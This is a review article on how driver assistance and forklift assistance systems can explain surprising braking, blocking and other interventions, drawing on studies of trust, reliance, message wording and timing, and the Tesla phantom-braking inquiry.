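# Explaining counter-intuitive decisions by driver assistance and forklift assistance systems

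## What a counter-intuitive decision is and what an explanation should achieve

Driver assistance systems warn or advise a human driver, or partly control the vehicle, while the driver remains responsible. In cars they include automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and speed-limit assistance. Comparable systems on forklifts may slow the truck in a bend, stop it for a pedestrian, or prevent the trained driver, called the operator, from lifting a load beyond a certain height. These systems usually do roughly what the user would have done, or they do nothing. Occasionally a system's action or recommendation conflicts with what the user expects. Such a decision is counter-intuitive, whether or not it is correct.

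A car travelling at 50 km/h down a street of parked vehicles might brake as it approaches a delivery van, even though the road looks clear to the driver. A forklift operator might be raising a pallet to the top shelf of a rack, as they have done a hundred times, when the mast stops a metre short and won't go higher. Both are interventions, in which the system brakes, steers, slows or blocks by itself. A warning, such as a buzzer, leaves the action to the human.

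### Three causes that look the same

Perhaps the car's radar picked up a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, where the driver can't see. Perhaps a camera read a 30 km/h sign, and the speed assistance is braking to hold the car to a limit the driver didn't intend to observe. Or perhaps the software mistook a shadow for an obstacle. Automatic braking with no real hazard present is called phantom braking.

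The same three explanations are possible for the forklift's decision. The load sensor may have detected that the pallet is heavier than the weight on its label. The warehouse manager may have capped lifting heights in that aisle to protect a sprinkler pipe. Or the sensor may be out of adjustment and the load is fine.

When a car slows down unexpectedly, the assistance system may have information that the driver lacks, it may serve a goal that the driver doesn't share, or it may be wrong. The driver should let the car brake if there is a pedestrian, weigh the speed limit against their reason for hurrying if the system is enforcing the limit, and press the accelerator if there is nothing there. But the deceleration feels the same in all three cases, which is why people want a reason. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham et al., 2025) argues that non-expert users of a system they generally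 trust ask for explanations mostly when it has surprised them. They then want to know whether their own intuition or the system is more likely to be right.

Robotics has a formal version of the problem. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, consider a robot that plans with a model $M^R$ (the current state, the goal, and what each action requires and does) and a person who has a different version, $M^H$, in mind. The robot's plan $\pi$ is the cheapest available in its own model but not in the person's:

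$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}, \qquad C(\pi, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the plan and $C^*$ the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives because it may otherwise topple. To someone who doesn't know this, the movements look pointless. On this account, an explanation is an edit to the person's model, and the goal is to find the shortest edit that makes the plan the lowest-cost one in that model. For Fetch, that edit is "moving requires a tucked arm". Listing every difference between the two models would also work, but the message would be very long.

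This handles missing information and unshared goals well, but it is much less useful when the system is wrong, because the setting assumes that the robot's model is correct and the person's needs fixing. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) mentions in passing that explaining may end in an error report if the robot's model turns out to be faulty. For a driver whose car brakes automatically, the possibility that the system is wrong is a large part of the problem.

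Software that learns its behaviour is another source of surprises. In an automated vehicle, software called the planner chooses the path and speed, and engineers can write its rules by hand or train it. Reinforcement learning trains a controller through trial and reward, without prescribing how to earn the reward. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists explainability among nine obstacles to using the method outside simulation, partly because a trained controller may find an unexpected way to control a system. The people who run the system then need to understand what the controller's actions are meant to achieve in the longer term and, after a failure, where the error came from. This is a reason to expect surprises from trained planners, but the paper gives no cases from vehicles and no estimate of how common such surprises are.

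### The driver's picture of the car and of the road

The same event can baffle one driver but not another. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) traces the need for an explanation to two kinds of mismatch in the driver's mind.

Drivers can be confused by the vehicle's behaviour or by something on the road. They have a mental model of the vehicle, a working idea of how the system behaves and why, which its behaviour sometimes contradicts. A driver who believes that cruise control only responds to the car in front won't understand why it slows for an empty bend. Drivers also have expectations about what belongs on the road. If they encounter a mattress on a motorway or a horse crossing a junction, they may look straight at it without grasping what it is or what it means for the car.

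A driver who misunderstands how the car behaves needs a different explanation from one who has missed a hazard. "This car slows before bends" corrects the driver's mental model, and the correction should last. After enough bends, the driver no longer needs to hear it (Rakotonirainy et al.). "Mattress ahead" is useful only for that one event and has to be given immediately. The system may also be unable to give it, because some recent hazard detection judges an object by its position relative to the vehicle's path, without classifying it. The car can then brake for an object without being able to tell the driver what it is.

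Whether an explanation is useful also depends on what the driver has already seen. When a car slows for a pedestrian, a message about the pedestrian is critical to safety if the driver has missed them, but clutter if the driver has been watching them for three seconds. Rakotonirainy and colleagues therefore propose using eye tracking to decide when to explain. Their framework is still mostly theoretical, with early findings from 37 experienced drivers and a passenger study still to come. It addresses vehicles that drive themselves for at least part of a journey, which goes beyond driver assistance. The two mismatches should also occur with driver assistance, since anyone using lane keeping also has a mental model of the car and a picture of the road.

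### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

According to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the standard reference on the subject, trust guides reliance but does not determine it, which is a reason to be careful about making trust the goal of an explanation. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows the system or overrules it. An operator may trust an automatic function but not use it because they have no time to engage it, are too busy, or are confident of doing better by hand. Conversely, operators who think a forklift's sensor is unreliable still comply when the system stops the mast.

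Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. In one of Lee and See's examples of overreliance, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators showed underreliance when they rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

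More trust is therefore not a goal in itself. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza et al., 2026) even treats the questionnaire answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. This is a premise of its scoring guide; the study didn't test whether people who give this answer go on to rely too much on the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) concludes from a review of 22 experiments that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on advice appropriately.

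If a driver was already going to brake when the car recommended it, the braking is no evidence of reliance on the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the system agreed from the start. About half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed compare only the final decision with the advice, so they can count coincidental agreement as adoption of the advice. Counter-intuitive decisions avoid this problem by definition, since the user expected something else.

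### A hundred surprising recommendations

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow or reject it, which makes four possible outcomes. The two good ones are following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. An invented example shows how differently two explanations can affect how often each outcome occurs.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations that surprise its user, and 80 are right. Without explanations, the user can't tell which are right and follows 60% of both the right and the wrong ones. The user then follows 48 right recommendations and rejects 8 wrong ones, making 56 correct decisions. If the explanations are merely persuasive, they sound reasonable every time, and the user follows 90% of both kinds. This gives 74 correct decisions, with 72 right recommendations followed and 2 wrong ones rejected. If the explanations instead help the user tell right from wrong,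 so that the user follows 90% of the right recommendations and only 20% of the wrong ones, the user follows 72 right recommendations and rejects 16 wrong ones, making 88 correct decisions.

The persuasive explanation looks like a smaller success, but if only 40 of the 100 are right, it lowers the number of good outcomes from 48 to 42.

| Invented case | Right, followed | Right, rejected (underreliance) | Wrong, followed (overreliance) | Wrong, rejected | Ends well |
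|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right, no explanation | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 56 |
| 80 right, persuasive | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| 80 right, helps to tell | 72 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 88 |
| 40 right, no explanation | 24 | 16 | 36 | 24 | 48 |
| 40 right, persuasive | 36 | 4 | 54 | 6 | 42 |
| 40 right, helps to tell | 36 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 84 |

If a share $p$ of recommendations is right, and the user follows a share $a$ of the right ones and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the share of good outcomes is $pa + (1-p)(1-b)$. When the user can't tell right advice from wrong, $a$ and $b$ both equal some $f$, and the expression becomes $1 - p + f(2p - 1)$. Raising $f$ then increases the share of good outcomes if $p$ is above one half and reduces it if $p$ is below.

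Signal detection theory, a tool from psychology, can separate the two effects. It distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from the criterion, the threshold of evidence at which a person says yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to decisions made with AI support. In the example, sensitivity is $d' = z(a) - z(b)$, where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A user who follows 60% of both right and wrong advice has a sensitivity of zero. Following 90% of both lowers the threshold but leaves sensitivity at zero. The user who follows 90% of right and 20% of wrong advice has a sensitivity of about 2.1 and almost the same threshold as the user who follows 60% of both.

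A surprising decision is right less often than the system's overall accuracy suggests, because errors are more likely to surprise the driver than correct decisions are. Suppose, in another invented case, that a system is right in 950 of 1,000 decisions, and that 30 of the right decisions and 45 of the 50 errors surprise the driver. Only 30 of the 75 surprising decisions, or 40%, are then right. The gap is smaller in real data. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets of people working with AI advice on tasks such as skin-cancer diagnosis and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of all cases but, by their figures, in only about 62% of the cases where it disagreed with the person. None of the datasets concerns driving, and the percentage for a particular brake or forklift system could be much higher or lower.

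The tally also gives all bad outcomes equal weight, although in a vehicle some are plainly worse than others. If ignoring a right recommendation does four times as much harm as following a wrong one, and 40 of 100 recommendations are right, the persuasive explanation reduces total harm from 100 units to 70, even though fewer cases end well. This is a reasonable argument for persuasion when the first error is so much more harmful, as with a pedestrian in the road. The explanation that helps the user tell right recommendations from wrong ones reduces harm much further, to 28 units.

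Designers often don't say which of these effects they want. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, reviewed 217 studies of systems that give advice, most of which didn't explicitly state the purpose of their explanations. They found nine purposes, including convincing users, helping them decide well, and letting them tell the system it is wrong. Experiments suggest that convincing users is easier than helping them decide well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which users followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but barely changed how often they rejected wrong advice.

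### What an explanation can contain

The simplest message, a what-message, describes the system's action ("braking"), while a why-message states the cause ("obstacle ahead"). A driver who has just felt the car brake sharply hardly needs a what-message, but it can be useful when the action is faint or has not started yet.

A why-message can be true without answering the user's question. Spillner and colleagues describe a household robot that puts a birthday cake out on the patio. Asked why, it could answer that the cake must stay cool, but the owner already knows that and wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, finds that people normally ask why P happened instead of Q, where Q, the "foil", is what they had expected. An explanation that answers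 this question is called contrastive. In the robot's case, it would be that the cake is too big for the fridge.

A counterfactual explanation identifies the change that would have produced the other result. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a rejected applicant who receives a list of the top 100 factors in the decision, when $200 more income would have reversed it. For a forklift, the explanation might be that the mast would rise the last metre if the pallet were 150 kg lighter. The operator then knows what to do next, which the word "overload" alone doesn't make quite as clear.

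Users seldom state their foils. A driver whose car brakes beside a van may have expected it to carry on, brake more gently or move over, and each expectation needs a different answer. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking the user, predicting the foil from a model of what the user knows, or offering the fact most likely to be new to the user. Asking is feasible on a stationary forklift but not during an emergency stop. Miller also found that people want one or two causes rather than the full set and find causes more satisfying than probabilities, which suits a small display.

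None of this guarantees that the user can tell a right decision from a wrong one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer. In its example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. A highlighted path lets anyone confirm this in seconds, but without it the person must solve the maze or take the claim on faith. By that test, "braking for your safety" is worthless, while "pedestrian, left, behind van" is good because the driver can look. "Load 1,450 kg, limit 1,300 kg at this height" is better still if the operator can compare the load weight with a delivery note.

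A faithful explanation names what actually caused the decision, not merely a plausible reason for it. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to how well people decide, as long as they can check the result. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, by contrast, warns that convincing but poorly chosen explanations lead people to follow flawed output. In a vehicle, both concerns seem to apply. If the car brakes for a shadow and the display reads "obstacle ahead", the driver looks, sees nothing and can reasonably override the braking. If the display instead gives a plausible reason that played no part, such as a speed limit that does apply, the driver confirms it but learns nothing about the fault.

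### Before, during or after

An explanation can come before, during or after the decision. Explanations given beforehand include training, the handbook and notices a few seconds ahead ("slowing for bend"). They leave the user time to think, but the system has to predict its own action, which may be impossible when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. During the decision, the user needs an explanation most urgently but has the least attention to spare. Rakotonirainy and colleagues warn that a badly timed message about a strange object can add to the confusion it is meant to clear up.

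The idea of following advice is also harder to apply when a system intervenes. A car that brakes for one second has finished before most drivers could weigh a reason, so an explanation can hardly change that event. It can, however, affect whether the driver stamps on the accelerator next time or switches the function off for good. Explanations given afterwards also come too late to protect the pedestrian or the pallet, but they leave time to give a contrastive answer, correct the user's mental model, and notice that the sensor needs cleaning.

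## Which unexpected driving manoeuvres make people ask why

In November 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to receive a growing number of complaints about Teslas braking for no visible reason. It had received 99 by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an inquiry into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the two-page summary closing the inquiry, describes the typical complaint. The car is travelling at highway speed under adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front. It then loses 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver can see no vehicle ahead in the lane. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², which is firm braking. Many drivers mentioned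 sunshine and shadows on the road.

Most of these drivers overrode the system by pressing the accelerator. They could see an empty lane, so they hardly needed a why-message to know what to do. But they couldn't tell what had triggered the braking, so they didn't know whether it would happen again a mile later. The summary doesn't identify the trigger either, although Tesla's data partly matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. NHTSA treats these events as separate from automatic emergency braking, which sounds an alarm and shows a collision warning when it intervenes.

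NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), published on 2 July. By then Tesla had received 25,731 reports and the agency 1,182. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900, or nearly four for every hundred cars. None involved a crash or an injury, and the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and new reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA adds that closing the inquiry is not a finding that the cars have no safety defect. Complaints also rose with publicity, including news of the inquiry, so they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked unexpectedly.

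### Seventeen odd manoeuvres in a simulator

Wiegand (2020), in *Exploration of Smart Infrastructure for Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied which manoeuvres make people want an explanation. She collected accounts of strange behaviour by automated cars from videos, blogs and news reports, and recreated 17 of the situations in a driving simulator. In one, the car waits more than a minute to turn left. In others, it stops at a green light, crawls along an open road or stays behind a slow truck that another car has just overtaken. Each of the 26 participants sat in the driver's seat through all 17 situations, thinking aloud, and could press a button when they wanted an explanation. The car drove itself completely, and they could not intervene.

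Across the 442 simulated drives, participants pressed the button 288 times during the odd behaviour and only 7 times afterwards, on average 24 seconds in. Only three situations led fewer than half of the participants to ask why: a needless lane change, a jerky drive into town, and an abrupt stop in the middle of a right turn. Wiegand included the abrupt stop twice. Fewer than half of the participants asked why when the car stood still for 5 seconds, but at least half did when it stood still for 20 seconds.

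Wiegand concludes that people are more likely to want an explanation when the unexpected behaviour lasts. This is probably true, but the button is biased towards long events, because five seconds leave little time to be puzzled, decide to ask and press it. Phantom braking lasts one to three seconds and would hardly register on this measure, yet it produced 25,900 reports. For a 2022 master's thesis, Brandebusemeyer measured the heart activity and skin conductance of 37 passengers on a real road, in a car driven by a hidden person. Both responded to the two staged surprises, a detour and an abrupt braking, and especially to the braking. Drivers may want an explanation for a short, sharp manoeuvre even when they don't ask for one.

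The participants' spoken thoughts give a fuller picture. Wiegand and colleagues sorted 2,499 statements into 37 themes and those into six categories.

| Category | Statements | Most frequent theme |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion and evaluation | 916 | Dissatisfaction with the driving (265) |
| Interpretation and reason | 527 | Looking for a cause in the surroundings or other traffic (252) |
| Capability of the car | 475 | Comparison with one's own driving (180) |
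| Interaction | 237 | Wanting to step in or change the driving (154) |
| Positive emotion and evaluation | 187 | Satisfaction with the driving (82) |
| Prediction | 157 | Confusion about what the car will do next (60) |

Only 138 statements explicitly expressed a wish for an explanation. Participants offered their own explanations far more often, but the experimenters had asked them to say why they thought the car was behaving as it did, which must have increased the number of these statements. Participants who blamed a faulty sensor early on tended to blame it for the rest of the session, and one decided that the car always had trouble at a particular junction, although the events there were unrelated. An unexplained surprise therefore still changes the driver's mental model.

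Participants reacted much better to one situation than to the rest. The car braked for no apparent reason, and after a while a child crossed the road. Some participants admitted that they wouldn't have noticed the child, and several praised the car. They needed no message because they could see the reason for themselves, which drivers never can in phantom braking.

### Near-crashes and everyday driving

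Wiegand chose strange situations. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) also included ordinary driving in *To Explain or Not to Explain*. They showed 18 participants, mostly US college students, 38 short dashcam clips covering merging, parking, traffic lights, stop signs and near-crashes. The participants imagined themselves as passengers in a self-driving car and rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was.

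Average ratings for the clips ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 on a ten-point scale, so some manoeuvres call for an explanation more than others. But people disagreed widely about the same clip, with a standard deviation of almost three points. They agreed most about a sudden brake and least about a car gradually speeding up.

Shen and colleagues report that explanations are highly necessary in near-crashes, but the correlation they found between near-crashes and ratings of the need for an explanation is only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The correlation is 0.12 for merging and lane changes, 0.11 for slowing down and practically zero for stop signs. This order is plausible, but 18 people and such weak correlations are little evidence for it. The group also labelled 1,103 clips and trained a model to predict when a viewer would need an explanation. Its best score was 0.68, on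 a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5, which is well below what a car would need to decide for itself when to explain.

The researchers had removed any clips in which the driver broke the law or took serious risks, so the remaining clips contained no mistakes. The ratings therefore show when people want an explanation for good driving, but not whether they want one more or less when the car makes a mistake.

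Shen's results point to near-crashes and Wiegand's to long waits, but the two studies measured different things. Shen's participants judged the need for an explanation after the clip, with no time limit, and the dangerous moments stood out. Wiegand's participants pressed a button during the event, and long, boring hold-ups gave them time to do it. This suggests that an assistance system should explain sharp braking even if nobody asks, and that the explanation can often come a few seconds later.

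### Passengers on real roads

Watching a clip carries no risk, so *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 passengers in a moving car. They rode one at a time along a 14.8 km route, which took about half an hour. A partition with half-mirrored glass hid the human driver, and the passengers believed that the car was driving itself. They could read, eat or use their phones, and said "now" whenever they wanted to know more about what the car was doing.

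Passengers asked about the car's actions 4.5 times on average, on a route with more than two dozen junctions. Two passengers never asked, and one asked 19 times. Of the actions they asked about, 30% were stops, 23% slowing down, 17% turns, 14% lane changes and only 5% acceleration. When passengers asked about a stop or a change of speed, they often wanted to know the reason as well as what the car was doing. The reason was usually a traffic light or other traffic. For turns and lane changes, they were typically content to know what the car was doing.

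About half the requests were for a what-message alone, and nobody wanted only a why-message. This may be because these passengers spent 42% of the time on their phones and only 29% looking out of the window. Someone who looks up from a screen first needs to know what is happening. A driver who is still responsible for the car should be watching the road, so probably needs the what-message less and the why-message more. The hidden driver also drove normally, so few requests can have concerned anything very unusual.

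*What and When to Explain* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier road study by the same group, tested displays of what the car had perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both. Some displays ran constantly and others appeared only in risky situations. Showing what the car had perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and situational awareness without adding mental effort, even though the display did not explain the car's actions. A passenger who sees a cyclist marked on the screen can presumably work out why the car is slowing. The same display might help with phantom braking if it showed an object where the driver can see there is none. However, the study measured how passengers felt about the ride, not whether they could spot a mistake.

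Listening to good human drivers is another way to find out what people need. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022), an Oxford thesis, is part of a line of work that drew its requirements from a study with 101 participants and from commentary driving, in which drivers say aloud what they see and intend. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) analyses videos of such drives, picking out the moments when the driver stopped, moved off or changed lanes. Drivers usually changed lanes to get round a parked vehicle, overtake, reach a faster lane or return to the normal one. Once the manoeuvre was over and the car was moving steadily, they turned to general remarks about the road layout or people on the pavement.

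Some of the commentary explains decisions that nobody had asked about. One driver gives a contrastive explanation, saying that going round a bus would have left the car stuck behind another vehicle. Another leaves space beside a vehicle and, before a passenger has had time to wonder why, explains that its lights are on and it may pull out. Commentary shows what a driver can put into words while driving, but not how much of it a listener wants, and few passengers would tolerate an hour of it.

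### An empty narrow road

In all these studies, the reason was often visible. Blumreiter and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example in which the driver can't see the reason. An assistance system tells the driver to stop at a narrow stretch of road that looks clear, because an emergency vehicle that has priority is approaching but is still out of sight. The table gives possible wordings for the system's message to the driver.

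| Type of message | Possible wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What-message | "Stop" | Whether there is any reason at all |
| Why-message | "Emergency vehicle approaching" | Why the driver can't carry on and make room later |
| Contrastive, for a driver who expected to carry on | "Wait here: ambulance coming the other way, no room for both" | Whether there is somewhere to pull in further along |
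| Contrastive, for a driver who expected to pull in further along | "Wait here: no passing place before you meet the ambulance" | How long the wait will be |

If the driver gets only the what-message, the instruction looks like a fault, and the sensible reaction to a fault is to drive on. The why-message is true and will satisfy many drivers, but not one who thinks there is time to get through. That driver accepts that there is an ambulance but disputes the need to stop here. The contrastive messages address this objection, provided the system correctly infers the driver's foil, the alternative the driver has in mind.

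Wiegand describes a similar case, in which a connected car brakes because it has received a message that an emergency vehicle will pass. Drivers who don't know this can't tell whether to intervene and may take over unnecessarily. Many of the simulator participants assumed that the car relied only on its own sensors, so a warning about something out of sight would seem wrong to them. Wiegand therefore suggests telling drivers where the information came from, for instance another vehicle. Participants also wanted to know how long they would have to wait, and drivers could check an estimate such as "about 20 seconds" for themselves.

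The wording could also state a purpose, such as "stopping to let an ambulance through". In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), 54 people explained how automated cars behaved in 14 situations, and 356 others judged the explanations. The judges rated explanations that gave the car's purpose as better than counterfactual ones, but they were answering a survey and had no decision to make. A driver who has to decide whether to stop may still be helped more by the less likeable message that there is no room for both.

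### The case against explaining everything

Shen and colleagues warn that if a car explained every action, passengers might switch the explanations off, or stop listening and miss the one that matters, though they didn't test this. Wiegand likewise expects explanations to annoy drivers when the cause is obvious or the same thing happens often. The figures from *TimelyTale* support the concern indirectly, since a car that announced every turn, stop and lane change on the study's route would have spoken many times more often than the average passenger asked for an explanation.

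Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study with 39 people in which drivers preferred more information, but the additional information may have slowed their response to hazards on the road. A slower response is a bigger problem than annoyance for someone who is driving, so asking drivers how much explanation they would like is a risky way to decide how much to give them.

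One remedy is to explain only when it matters. In the 2023 road study, Kim and colleagues found that an estimate of traffic risk could control when explanations appear, which was particularly useful when passengers felt overwhelmed. Such a filter suits near-crashes, but it would miss most of Wiegand's situations, such as a car standing at a green light, which are puzzling but not especially dangerous. It would also give no explanation for phantom braking if the software estimated risk from what is really on the road.

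Another remedy is to keep the first message short and let the user ask for more. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, describes proposals for a conversational assistant that works this way. It also notes that people who ask for explanations sometimes want to correct the car, for example by telling it that a pedestrian isn't going to cross. Wiegand's participants also wanted to correct the car and were frustrated that they couldn't. A driver using cruise control can already overrule the car with the accelerator, as the Tesla drivers did, so the explanation has to arrive before the driver decides whether to press it.

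It is much less clear how far the need for an explanation depends on the person. Shen and colleagues found that drivers they classed as aggressive rated explanations 18% less necessary than cautious drivers did, but the correlation was weak (−0.14) and driving style is not the same as experience. Familiarity with the system should matter more. *TimelyTale* was aimed at passengers who were unfamiliar with automated cars. Experienced passengers would presumably ask about red lights less often, but they might ask more about unusual manoeuvres because they would know what the car normally does.

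These findings are of limited use to designers of driver assistance systems because of the level of automation studied. Wiegand, Shen and Kim (in both studies) put people in cars that drove themselves, or seemed to. More recent work often concerns self-driving vehicles too. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025), for example, consider vehicles that operate without human input within a fixed area. Without an explanation, a passenger in such a car is puzzled or uneasy, whereas a driver using an assistance system has to choose, within a second or two, between letting the car brake and pressing the accelerator.

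## Automatic braking in a simulator: what to say and when

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), which later studies often cite, tested 64 Stanford students in a driving simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove manually for about half an hour over a 12 km course of city streets, suburbs and highway. When debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, a voice spoke, and about a second later the car braked automatically.

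Each student was in one of four groups of 16. One group heard a what-message, "Car is braking", which Koo and colleagues call a "how" message. Another heard the why-message "Obstacle ahead". A third heard both in one sentence, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard no message.

### The best-liked message and the safest one

Students who heard only the what-message drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the what-message and the why-message drove best, averaging 1.06 times. For students who didn't hear the what-message, hearing the why-message made no difference to their driving.

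But the students felt worst about the combined message. They were least anxious, annoyed and frustrated with the why-message alone, although it did not produce the safest driving. Those who heard a reason, with or without the what-message, also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (24.3 against 21.4, apparently out of 40).

This result is less solid than its reputation suggests. The gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is large, but running off the road was one of six driving measures, and the other five, including collisions and speeding, showed no significant effect. The test statistic for the road-edge result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six measures. The paper also does not report the direct comparison a designer most needs, between the combined message and the why-message alone.

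The average emotion scores in the paper are probably from before the researchers reversed the scale. Higher scores are supposed to mean better feelings, yet the unpopular combined message averages 15.57 and the more popular alternative 11.75. The paper also wrongly reports the p-value as below 0.001, when the test statistic implies about 0.02.

Koo and colleagues expected drivers to like the combined message, and they attribute its unpopularity to overload. The driver has to take in what the car is doing and what is on the road at the same moment, and decide which to think about first. They argue that the combined message nevertheless makes driving safer because it helps drivers stay responsible for a car they partly control. "Car is braking" on its own suggests that the car is in charge. The driver then becomes passive and neglects even the steering, which the car never took over, and still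 wonders why the car is braking.

All of this is plausible, but the experiment measured neither mental workload nor the drivers' sense of responsibility. The students may simply have disliked the length of the combined message. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and ends before the brakes come on. The combined message takes 2.8 seconds, so the car would have been braking for most of it. "Braking, obstacle" might be just as safe and less irritating, but the experiment didn't test it. A real obstacle also caused every automatic braking, so the results don't show which message would help with phantom braking.

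*Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (Dixon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studied cars that can block the driver's input or take control away, for instance in immediate danger. In a simulator, 46 people experienced such interventions and saw three versions of a text message afterwards. Including the reason improved understanding, trust and appropriate reliance, compared with a message about who now had control. This agrees with Koo's result, even though the message was written and came after the event. But people's opinion of the intervention depended mainly on the driving situation and only slightly on the text, so better wording probably won't change the mind of a driver who thinks the car shouldn't have intervened.

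### Seven seconds before or one second after

Koo's messages all came just before the braking. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied the timing. Their 32 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself, and they couldn't take over. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes or taking another route.

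On one drive, the car gave no explanation. On another, it gave one seven seconds before acting ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."), and on another, it gave one within a second after acting ("Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."). On the remaining drive, it announced its planned action and asked for permission seven seconds later.

Participants trusted the car more when it explained its action beforehand than when it explained afterwards or not at all. They also preferred it to the car that gave no explanation. When Du and colleagues averaged the early and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four drives. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the car that asked for permission than to the one that only explained in advance, and they thought the car that asked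 was less intelligent. But when they ranked the drives by trust, they placed the two about equally.

Each condition used different events, which weakens the comparison. The early explanations accompanied an oversized vehicle, a traffic jam and an approaching police car. The late ones accompanied a police car on the shoulder, a road hazard and a truck that had stopped abruptly. Part of the difference in trust may be due to the truck rather than the timing of the explanations.

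Du and colleagues use their result to interpret a 2018 simulator experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler on takeover requests. These occur when an automated car prompts the driver to resume control, usually because it has reached the limit of what it can handle. Each of the 40 participants experienced three requests, some with more obvious causes than others. Half of the participants received an explanation, but only after the request.

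These explanations had no overall effect on trust or acceptance. Trust fell after a request caused by roadworks in the group that received explanations, but held steady in the other group. However, participants who received explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for its requests.

If the aim is a correct mental model, a late explanation can succeed even when the trust score stays flat or drops. A driver who learns that the car can't cope with roadworks has good reason to trust it less there. However, Körber measured how well people felt they understood the system, and they may feel they understand it when they don't.

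### Notice or reasons?

An explanation given in advance also warns the driver that something is about to happen, and this warning alone might account for its popularity. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of early warning and explanation separately in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* Their 23 participants played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself towards a construction zone. In every condition, a beep sounded 15 seconds before the critical point to tell them to take over. Each participant took over four times: once with the beep alone, once with the reason straight after the beep, once with a spoken notice 15 seconds before the beep, and once with an early notice that included the reason.

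| What the driver heard | Average rank (1 = best, 4 = worst) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early notice, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early notice with the reason, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Participants clearly preferred the versions with early notice. Adding the reason slightly improved the average rank in both cases, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Participants felt least rushed with early notice and no reason. Trust and the other measures of workload did not differ significantly.

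The reason may have had so little effect because it was so long. The voice described a red car that had changed lanes three times in ten seconds, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and told the participant to take over before the construction zone. The participants heard this in German, but in English it comes to 35 words, or about 14 seconds of speech, nearly all the time between the beep and the critical point. One participant said they knew from the beep what to do but then "forgot because the explanation distracted me". Eight found even the early version too long or too full of information. The pandemic cut the study to less than half its planned size, and the results concern people's opinions, not how well they took over.

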